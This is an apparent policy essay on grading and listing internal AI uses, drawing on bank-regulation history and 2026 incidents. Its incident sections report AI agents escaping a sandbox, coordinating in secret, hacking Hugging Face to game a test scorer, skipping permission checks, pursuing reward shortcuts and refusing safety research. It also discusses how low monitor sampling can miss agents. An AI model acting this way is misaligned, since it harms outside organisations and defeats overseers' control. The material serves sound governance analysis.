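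Institutions would make this assessment twice, before and after accounting for their controls. If a use drops from high to low only because an employee approves every output, the two grades show how the risk would rise without that approval. Under the draft, one function within the institution would also settle disputed grades, so the department that wanted a tool would not make the final decision on its grade. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* adds that institutions would match their controls to the assessed materiality.

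MAS is giving institutions plenty of time to comply. Its requirements for oversight and risk-management systems take effect in October 2027, and those for controls over the life of an AI system follow in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore closes consultation on guidelines*. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. Banks could be using agents for quite different work by the time all the requirements take effect.

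Britain's rules, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects these banks to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality combines size with purpose, much as in SR 26-2. When banks assess the complexity of an AI model, they can consider how hard it is to explain and whether its designers or data have introduced bias. The regulator also expects an informed party to review the tiering from time to time, an expectation not specifically included in SR 26-2.

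Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers AI models at all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Institutions give each model a risk rating and scale their oversight to match. The rating factors include the model's autonomy and the growth of the portfolio it covers. Considering growth may help institutions notice a model before it becomes important.

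| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Generative and agentic AI | Main factors in the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Issued April 2026, not enforceable | Left out | Exposure, purpose, inherent risk |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Final, in force from October 2027 | Covered | Impact, complexity, reliance (as drafted) |
| SS1/23 (UK) | In force since May 2024 | No specific exclusion | Size, purpose, complexity |
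| E-23 (Canada) | Final, in force from May 2027 | Covered | Size, growth, purpose, complexity, autonomy |

### Grading one agent under two schemes

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering or other crimes. Suppose a bank has an agent that reads each alert from its monitoring software, looks through the customer's records, and drafts the report. Six investigators check, correct and file about 9,000 drafts a year, or roughly seven each per working day.

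SR 26-2 doesn't apply to this agent. The regulators have also withdrawn a 2021 statement on managing the risks of models used against money laundering, so a US bank has even less guidance. The bank could still apply the reasoning in SR 26-2. The agent's exposure is hard to state in dollars because it manages no portfolio, but the bank might call it medium. The agent helps the bank meet a legal duty, and that purpose makes it material whatever its exposure. Its inherent risk is high because it runs on a large language model and the customer records are often incomplete. The agent would therefore get heavy oversight.

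The draft MAS test gives a similar result in a different way. Impact is high, because a failure could lead the bank to miss a crime or report an innocent customer to the authorities. Complexity is also high. Reliance is perhaps medium, as long as an investigator really checks each draft. The bank might reasonably grade the use high before controls and medium after them.

Now suppose the bank cuts the team from six investigators to two. Each must check about 20 drafts a day, so many drafts will probably get little more than a glance. Neither the agent nor its purpose has changed. Under the MAS test, the bank should notice that it relies on the agent more and that the control behind the agent's medium grade has weakened. A bank using SR 26-2's logic could notice the same thing, since exposure includes how much the output matters to decisions. But if the bank measured exposure by the number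 of reports, that number would still be 9,000.

SR 26-2's emphasis on purpose can also make a grade too high. A tool that only corrects the spelling in these reports arguably serves the same legal duty as the agent, but its failure would matter far less. The MAS questions about impact and reliance make it easier to tell the two tools apart.

The MAS draft is also more useful when staff disagree about a grade. The department that runs the agent might say that the grade after controls should be low because a person signs every report, and risk staff might reply that the signers are rushed. Under the draft, a designated function settles the dispute. SR 26-2 asks for clear responsibilities but doesn't say who should do this.

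### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules

Supervisors scale their oversight of whole banks mainly by size. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter standards on US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise that threshold in 2015, when his bank had about $40 billion in assets and was growing.

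In May 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter bank standards to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In October 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories. The lightest, Category IV, covered banks in that middle range with low scores on some other measures of risk. The Federal Reserve would run stress tests on them every two years instead of every year. Those with less than $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding were also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, a rule that makes a bank hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

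| End of year | SVB's total assets | What had happened to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $51 billion | SVB had just passed the original $50 billion threshold |
| 2018 | $57 billion | Congress had raised the main threshold to $250 billion |
| 2019 | $71 billion | The Federal Reserve had created the four categories |
| 2020 | $116 billion | SVB had passed $100 billion |
| 2021 | $211 billion | SVB was in Category IV |

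SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, and its deposits grew greatly during a boom in venture capital. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. None of the measures used to set the categories, including total assets, directly captured the uninsured share of deposits.

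Interest rates rose steeply in 2022. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023). Barr put the failures of SVB's board and managers first. SVB measured its risk from changing interest rates with the kind of model that SR 11-7 was meant to keep in check. The model showed too much risk, so in 2022 managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. The change lowered the model's estimate of risk, although the bank's actual position was the same.

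Barr also blamed the supervisors for not fully appreciating how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and for doing too little to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

Supervisors were also slow to regrade SVB. It passed $100 billion at the end of 2020, but supervisors did not issue its first ratings under the system for large banks until August 2022. Because of transition periods and the two-year testing cycle, the bank would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The delays were sensibly meant to give a growing bank time to prepare, but SVB nearly doubled in size during 2021 alone.

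### How much the lighter rules mattered

Barr concluded that the 2019 rules had made supervision less effective by lowering standards and encouraging a less assertive approach. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The review estimated that, under the earlier rules, SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

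Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they had caused SVB's failure. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who later took the same post, also criticised the emphasis on lighter rules as a cause and wanted an independent investigation. Several facts support their side. SVB's largest unrealised losses by far, about $15 billion, were on securities it planned to hold until they matured, and the old rules would not have deducted those losses from its regulatory capital either. More frequent stress tests might have missed the danger, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling. Ordinary liquidity rules do not prepare a bank to lose most of its deposits in two days.

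Other official reviews also put much of the blame on supervision. The Government Accountability Office reported in April 2023 that supervisors knew about SVB's weaknesses but did not escalate them adequately. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervision had not kept pace with SVB's growth.

Still, the lighter rules probably made some difference. A supervisor can leave a finding open for months, as happened repeatedly at SVB, but a bank that breaches a numerical requirement has to report the shortfall and explain how it will fix it. The full liquidity rule might have forced SVB to do that in 2022. Congress allowed the Federal Reserve to keep stricter standards for banks of SVB's size, so SVB's treatment was partly the Federal Reserve's own choice. Most plausibly, bad management caused the failure, weak supervision let the problems continue, and lighter rules removed some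 chances to stop them. One bank's collapse can't show how much each contributed, and the most detailed account comes from the Federal Reserve, which was reviewing its own work.

### Banks that stop just short of a threshold

Crossing a regulatory threshold is expensive, so some banks limit their size to avoid it. New York Community Bancorp openly managed its size to stay under Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold. Its assets were $48.6 billion at the end of 2014, slightly above $50 billion at the end of 2015, $48.9 billion at the end of 2016 and $49.1 billion at the end of 2017. It stayed under the threshold in 2015 because the rule used an average over four quarters. After Congress raised the threshold, the bank grew to $51.9 billion by the end of 2018.

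New York Community Bancorp crossed $100 billion in assets in 2023 by buying much of Signature Bank, which had failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by about 70%, citing the tougher requirements for banks above $100 billion, and its shares fell 38% in a day. It also announced large losses on property loans, so the threshold does not explain the whole fall. But the episode suggests that a bank may have to change a lot at once when crossing a single threshold sharply increases its obligations.

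*Differential Bank Behaviors Around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found the same behaviour more widely, with banks slowing their growth as they approached the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. At $10 billion, a bank comes under the federal consumer protection regulator and a cap on debit card fees. The cap is roughly 21 cents plus 0.05% of each purchase, compared with an average fee of about 44 cents before it was introduced, so a bank with many cardholders can lose a lot of income by growing slightly past that size.

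In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao used this clustering to estimate what regulation costs banks. They reasoned that a bank will give up profitable growth to stay below a threshold only if crossing it would cost more than the lost profit. Their estimates were substantial, but well below the costs that banks reported.

Size can also overstate a bank's risk. During the pandemic, many small banks grew because they made government-guaranteed loans to local businesses. In November 2020, regulators let banks that had under $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 keep using their 2019 size for certain rules until the end of 2021. This was sensible because the new loans carried little risk, but regulators had to write a special rule to correct for the size measure.

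### What a grading scheme for AI should expect

Grading AI uses by figures that are easy to count, such as the number of users or the monthly bill, has the same weakness as grading banks by total assets, because a small use can still carry serious risk. An agent with two users and a tiny budget, for example, may be able to switch off a monitor. A high figure is a good reason to examine a use more closely, but a low one is not evidence that the use is safe.

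Grades will also become outdated as AI uses change. SVB took a year to nearly double in size, but an engineer can give an agent access to a new code repository in a minute. An average over four quarters, or an annual review, would be far too slow to catch that change. MAS and the Federal Reserve could reasonably give banks time to prepare for stricter rules because building a compliance department takes time. But an AI use needs heavy oversight before it gains dangerous access, even if that means delaying the access.

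Staff will adjust their behaviour to the threshold, as banks do. Splitting is easier for a team than for a bank trying to stay under $100 billion, because a team can register one agent as three separate uses, each with a third of the permissions and a score just below the threshold. Reviewers should therefore group entries that share a model, an owner or a workflow, and grade the group as well as its parts. Teams will also ask for a higher threshold, as Becker did, and some will be right. Alvero, Ando and Xiao's work suggests checking how much time reviews really take before accepting a team's own estimate of the burden.

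## Listing internal uses and finding what the law already requires

A use missing from the list gets no grade and therefore no oversight. Starting with 300 short entries is better than starting with 40 thorough ones, because owners can add detail later.

### What each entry records

Charnock and colleagues drew up questions that a developer should answer about its internal models as a group, such as how long they work before a person steps in. Most of the questions also suit a single use. An entry can fit on one page if it records:

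- the model and its version, and whether customers can use the same one
- the job, in a sentence
- everything the system can read, change or start, including other AI systems
- how many people use it, who employs them and who vetted them
- how long it runs before a person looks at its work
- which safeguards the organisation has removed, compared with the public version, and which remain
- one named owner.

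Access is the easiest of these to get wrong, because staff tend to record the access they intended a system to have. In July 2026 Anthropic finished reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into the live systems of three organisations. An entry copied from the test plan would probably have listed internet access as "none". Somebody should test the connection before filling in that line.

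The owner should be a person rather than a team, since team members can each assume that someone else is watching. If the owner leaves, a new one should be listed in the entry that week.

### Five uses at a fictional lab

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 600 staff and revenue of $900 million last year. It sells access to one model and is testing a more capable successor that it has not released. Its list includes these five uses:

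| Use | Model | What it can reach | Who uses it | Safeguards removed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes assistant | Public model | Meeting transcripts | 550 staff | None | Office manager |
| Coding agent | Public model | All company code; can merge changes into the code that trains new models | 70 engineers | None | Head of training |
| Research agents | Unreleased model | A sandbox, meaning a sealed test network | 8 researchers | Refusal training and misuse filters | Head of model testing |
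| Contractor feedback interface | Unreleased model | Chat only | 2,000 contractors, hired through two outside firms | Misuse filters | Nobody named |
| Key-rotation agent | Small, older model | Keys to the store of model weights | Nobody; it runs every Sunday night | None | An engineer who left in May |

Contractors use the feedback interface to chat with the unreleased model and rate its answers, and Larkfield trains the model on their ratings. The key-rotation agent costs a few cents a week to run. It replaces the digital keys that protect Larkfield's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the agent can reach Larkfield's most valuable asset.

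### Choosing what counts as one use

Grading uses takes more work than grading models, since Larkfield has only three models. But grading models would give the notes assistant and the coding agent the same grade, and the key-rotation agent would get the lowest grade in the company because its model is the weakest.

Grading each task has the opposite fault. The coding agent merges about 300 changes a week, most of them a few lines long, and a reviewer would call any one of them minor. Suppose one change in 2,000 contains a serious flaw that the tests miss. That chance looks tiny on a score sheet, but the agent merges 15,600 changes a year, so Larkfield should expect about eight such flaws.

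A use lies between the two. Larkfield should make a new entry whenever a change in access, job or people would change what could go wrong. It should keep work in one entry when that work runs under the same credentials for the same purpose, however many tasks it involves.

Even then, it can be difficult to say where one "system" stops. Kwon and Casper argue that this can happen when internal systems call on one another and rewrite each other's code, and that no single check will catch the combined risk. Larkfield's coding agent is an example, because it changes the code that produces the model the research agents run on. No choice of unit removes this problem. The most a list can do is record the links, so that whoever grades the coding agent knows which systems its changes affect.

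General chat tools are hard to list for a different reason. If 550 people can ask an assistant anything, they will use it for thousands of purposes, too many to record separately. One entry for the assistant is enough if Larkfield grades it by the most consequential use staff are allowed to make of it, rather than by what they usually do. An employee who connects the assistant to the payroll system has created a new use and must add an entry for it.

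Larkfield will still want to sort the list by model. If testers find that the public model can be tricked into running hidden instructions, the security team needs to know within the hour which uses depend on that model. The lawyers will also need the list sorted this way, because the law largely applies model by model.

### Finding uses that nobody reported

Staff forget to report some uses and would rather not report others, since an entry may lead to a review. Larkfield therefore has to look for uses as well as ask staff about them. Three kinds of record are useful, though each misses some uses.

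Access logs record which accounts sent requests to a model. Larkfield can list every account that did so in the past 90 days and ask the owner of each unfamiliar account what it is for. This will find most uses, but not those exempted from logging.

Computing bills fill some of that gap, because a use that leaves no log still costs money. Invoices from outside suppliers, including the firms that hire contractors, help in the same way. Small expenses are hard to spot in bills, though, and the key-rotation agent would cost too little to notice.

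Checking credentials is the best way to find small uses of AI with dangerous access. Larkfield starts with the assets it most needs to protect (the weights, the training code, the monitors and any confidential records) and lists every account that can read or change them. The key-rotation agent's account would be near the top of that list. The search can still miss an agent that an employee runs under their own login, because the account looks like a person's.

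An incident at Anthropic in 2026 combined several of these problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) describes how an employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, and old instructions let those agents skip permission checks and run unmonitored. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident, so an agent that did no visible damage might have run for much longer.

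Monitoring can't replace these searches, because it often covers only a sample of requests. At the time of the report, Anthropic's automated monitoring covered the most common coding agents far more closely than other internal tool-using software, where it sampled 0.2% of requests. Sampling may be a sensible way to look for misbehaviour across many requests, but at that rate an agent that sends one request a week would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample over a year. Listing the agent requires only a record that its account exists, which takes much less work than reading what the agent did.

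Finally, Larkfield should list every setting that turns off a safeguard or a log, and find out what traffic each one affects. Without this, it could easily miss the kind of problem Anthropic had with its contractors.

### The contractor gap at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that automated filters against biological weapons had been off for one large group of users for 11 months. These filters, called classifiers, block a model's answer if it could help somebody make such a weapon. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

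About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside firms had vetted them, but many of those firms' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired.

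A single setting caused the gap. The contractors' traffic carried a flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. The flag also turned off the classifiers' logging, so none of the traffic reached the people who reviewed suspicious conversations. Nobody could find that traffic afterwards without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic eventually did that by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human users had written during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from tests in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers.

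These numbers are somewhat reassuring. Sixty-two transcripts in 133 million exchanges is very few, and a flag does not mean the person learned anything useful. But the search depended on one model's judgment, and a careful attacker would have spread a question over many innocent-looking messages. Anthropic rated the overall risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible. According to thezvi, the company worried most that one such mistake made it more likely that there were others. The company also raised its February rating from very low to low.

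"Internal" had come to cover both employees and 50,000 people hired by other firms, and the usual reasons for accepting weaker safeguards with employees did not apply to the second group. If Anthropic had kept an accurate entry for the feedback platforms that recorded who employed the users, who had vetted them and which safeguards were off, a reviewer could have quickly seen the problem. But an engineer who did not know about the flag's effects would have written "none" under safeguards removed, so the surest check is to send a forbidden test question through each route and see whether the filter blocks it.

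Larkfield's contractor interface has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its filters are off by choice, and that choice is at least documented, but nobody is accountable for it.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Once the list is reasonably complete, the organisation can work out what the law already requires for each entry. Most organisations that use AI internally will find few requirements, since the American state laws on internal use cover only the largest developers.

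California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. A developer can therefore largely prepare for the two together.

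The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to companies that have trained or begun training one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Two of the framework's required topics directly concern internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

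Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the amount of computing it uses, or how much of the company's work depends on it. Larkfield's research agents serve eight people, so their use is not extensive by headcount, but they may use more computing in a night than the notes assistant does in a year.

The ambiguity of "extensively" has a limited effect because the word applies only to the first duty, the review that accompanies a decision. The second duty covers internal use whether or not it is extensive, so a developer can't claim that a model used by eight people is outside the law altogether. Still, a review does the most good when a developer is deciding whether to start using a model, and a developer that reads "extensively" narrowly can put that review off. Larkfield should write its own definition, perhaps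 more than 50 users or any ability to change training code, weights or monitors. It may prefer to keep its framework vague, because New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one.

California and New York also require developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial intelligence models*, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state's new AI office must agree to any other schedule.

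The public will not see these summaries. California's bill originally required developers to publish their internal risk assessments, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. This is unfortunate because contractors on a feedback platform may be the first to notice a missing filter.

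Both states set the level of harm very high. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. New York lists how this could happen: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

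These figures are far too high for a materiality threshold. If Larkfield used them, it could give light oversight to an agent that might leak every employee's medical records or ruin a $200 million training run. The law sets a minimum for a few extreme dangers and leaves the organisation to grade other risks itself.

The law can also miss a use because coverage depends on the model. Larkfield trained its small, older model with far less than 10^26 operations, so the key-rotation agent, which runs on that model, does not count as internal use of a frontier model, whatever systems it can access. The law applies to the agent only indirectly, because the framework must cover how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering.

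The contractor interface is harder to classify. The New York State Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excluded access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Contractors rating answers for training fit that exclusion, so Larkfield need not publish the report that accompanies a release. It is unclear whether use by 2,000 people at other firms counts as "internal use", since the Act doesn't define that term. Larkfield should assume that it does. Otherwise the company would assess the interface neither as a release nor as internal use.

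Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and usually 15 days in California. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, as Counsel Stack's copy of the Californian law confirms for that state. Most of New York's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so Larkfield would not normally have to report what its research agents do in such a test.

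New York's research exemption covers only accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and a public computing consortium called Empire AI. Companies have no equivalent exemption, so Larkfield can't leave the research agents out of its assessments by calling them research.

Neither state has an independent way to verify what developers report. Illinois goes further with SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor checking how a developer handles internal use will need a record to compare it against, and a dated list of uses is the obvious place to start.

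### What the EU AI Act might require

The European Union's AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and whether the Act covers it is disputed. The dispute is about when the Act begins to apply. A company that develops an AI system comes under the Act when it places the system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use" in the EU.

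Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that these words cover a developer that runs an AI system in-house. In support, it also cites the Act's coverage of organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and of systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. On this reading, Larkfield could not avoid the Act by running the coding agent in California if engineers in a Dublin office relied on its work.

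The best textual counterargument is that, for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, the Act refers only to placing a model on the market and not to putting it into service, so a model the developer never sells would be outside its scope. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because developers seldom run a bare model; they build it into a system with tools and permissions. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.

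The same recital would exempt a company from the obligations for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The notes assistant might qualify. But general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category intended for the most capable ones, would remain under the relevant obligations in every case, so the recital would be a weak defence for a frontier developer. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them.

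Two research exemptions complicate matters. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is put into service or placed on the market.

A developer could read Article 2(6) broadly and argue that nearly everything an AI laboratory does is scientific research, including using one model to build the next. Apollo Research reads it narrowly, because the word "sole" rules out mixed purposes and a recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act still covers. Apollo Research also looks to EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions at laboratory scale. Its examples of scientific research in AI include deliberately training a model with a flaw in order to study that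 flaw. The European Commission could read the article more broadly, perhaps to accommodate research on the scale of a particle accelerator.

The narrow reading is more convincing, because the broad one would exempt almost all of a developer's most consequential internal work. Kwon and Casper also read Article 2(6) narrowly, though they note that important boundaries in the Act remain untested. Both analyses come from people who want more oversight of internal deployment, and a company's lawyers would no doubt argue more strongly for the broad reading.

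Larkfield's coding agent would probably fail the Article 2(6) test on either reading, because it runs on a model that the company developed to sell. The contractor interface would fail the narrow reading because it exists to improve a future product, but it might instead be exempt under Article 2(8) as development before release. The research agents could also be exempt under Article 2(8) while they are used only to test an unreleased model. It is unclear how far that exemption extends, for example whether it covers every stage of training.

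The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems apply to those classed as high-risk, so being within its scope does not always mean heavy duties. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for a fresh assessment after material changes and, according to Charnock and colleagues, a description of how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Larkfield could write most of that description from its list.

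The list should also record the date each model first did ordinary work for the company. Once Larkfield's engineers start using the unreleased model to fix bugs, the company can no longer safely rely on Article 2(8) for that model, even if the research agents are still testing it in their sandbox.

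## Whether research-only use can be overseen lightly

Three incidents in 2026 exposed serious weaknesses in the case for overseeing research lightly, although that case has good arguments behind it. Many people believe that experiments are safer than ordinary work, and the EU's research exemptions reflect this belief. An organisation that shares it will be tempted to give light oversight to everything it labels research.

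### The case for light oversight

A model in a well-built sandbox can damage little. Larkfield's research agents cannot read personnel files and, unlike its coding agent, they cannot change training code. The eight specialists who run the research agents probably know the model's faults better than anyone else in the company. An experiment may last only an afternoon, and the researchers can stop it without affecting customers.

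Safety research also needs models without their usual safeguards. A team testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has to switch off the filters that would block the task. Otherwise, the team would mostly be measuring the filters, and the developer might release the model without knowing what it could do for an attacker who got past them. Refusals obstruct other safety work too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that some models often refused to help with safety research, though it found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging it (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

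Strict oversight is also slow and expensive. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI moved safety experiments to more secure environments before other work, but they were still delayed. A safety study delayed by two months may finish after the company has released the model being studied.

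### The case against

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI gave three reasons in November 2026 for controlling research more strictly. Researchers work with models that have not finished the safety training and review needed for release. They sometimes run these models in larger configurations than any public release. Models in training also take vast numbers of actions that no person reads individually.

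Unfinished safety training matters because a model may behave worse partway through development than on release. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that caused most of the trouble in July. It found that the model probed its environment for unintended shortcuts more and more often as training went on, because the shortcuts sometimes earned it a reward. Customers normally get a model only after the developer has tried to correct such behavior, but researchers may use it while the behavior is still becoming more frequent.

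As an example of a large configuration, OpenAI cited the 10,000 agents it used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. A capability test on a single agent poorly predicts what 10,000 could do together, since they can divide the work and share what they find.

There are also too many actions for people to review each one. If 10,000 agents take 500 actions each, a person who read one action every ten seconds would need about seven working years to read all 5 million. Automated monitors can read them all, but then the safety of the experiment depends on how good the monitors are.

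METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that tests before release do not catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. METR compared AI developers to scientists who study dangerous pathogens and must take strong precautions long before anyone uses their results. The comparison supports strict oversight of some research but not all, since biologists need fewer precautions for baker's yeast than for anthrax.

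The need to remove safeguards is the weakest argument for light oversight. It is a good reason to switch off a filter, but a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests needs stronger controls of other kinds.

### The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The main model was a prototype that the company did not intend to release and that a small number of staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to customers, with reduced safeguards. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

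Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI found that they gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

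METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The data also left out a small part of the activity. But even if the true number of attackers were half METR's estimate, the lapse would be far from minor.

Most grading schemes would probably have rated this use low beforehand. It had few users, no customers and no part in the company's ordinary work, and it ran in a sandbox. Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The July test was an evaluation, so it fell into neither category.

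The sandbox was expected to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but it failed to. The small number of staff was also misleading, because they had launched tens of thousands of agents, which a scheme that counts people but not agents would have missed.

OpenAI had several warnings. On about May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access that they were not supposed to have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of a system inside the research environment. They took that system offline and strengthened some controls. Cyber testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day.

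Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, 11 days after the agents got online, and only because other agents were interfering with its own infrastructure. It connected the two events on July 20. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

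People and tools detected a change, but the company kept treating the evaluation as routine. Light oversight includes monitoring for changes, but this is of little use unless someone has the authority to stop the work and a reason to suspect it is dangerous.

Some of OpenAI's product safeguards might have prevented most of the damage. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its coding product. This could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its earlier level. An automated reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and METR did not check these results. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI removed more safeguards than the test required.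 It had to turn off the filters that block hacking, because hacking was the task, but it is much less clear why the agents had to work without a reviewer or firm instructions to stay within bounds.

OpenAI described the incident as an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of persistent models, contact between agents and tasks that may have been impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. If impossible tasks were the main cause, careful test design could prevent a repeat without much extra oversight. A British test later the same month makes that explanation less likely.

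### A British test with internet access

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times that July, using seven models. It gave the agents access to the internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

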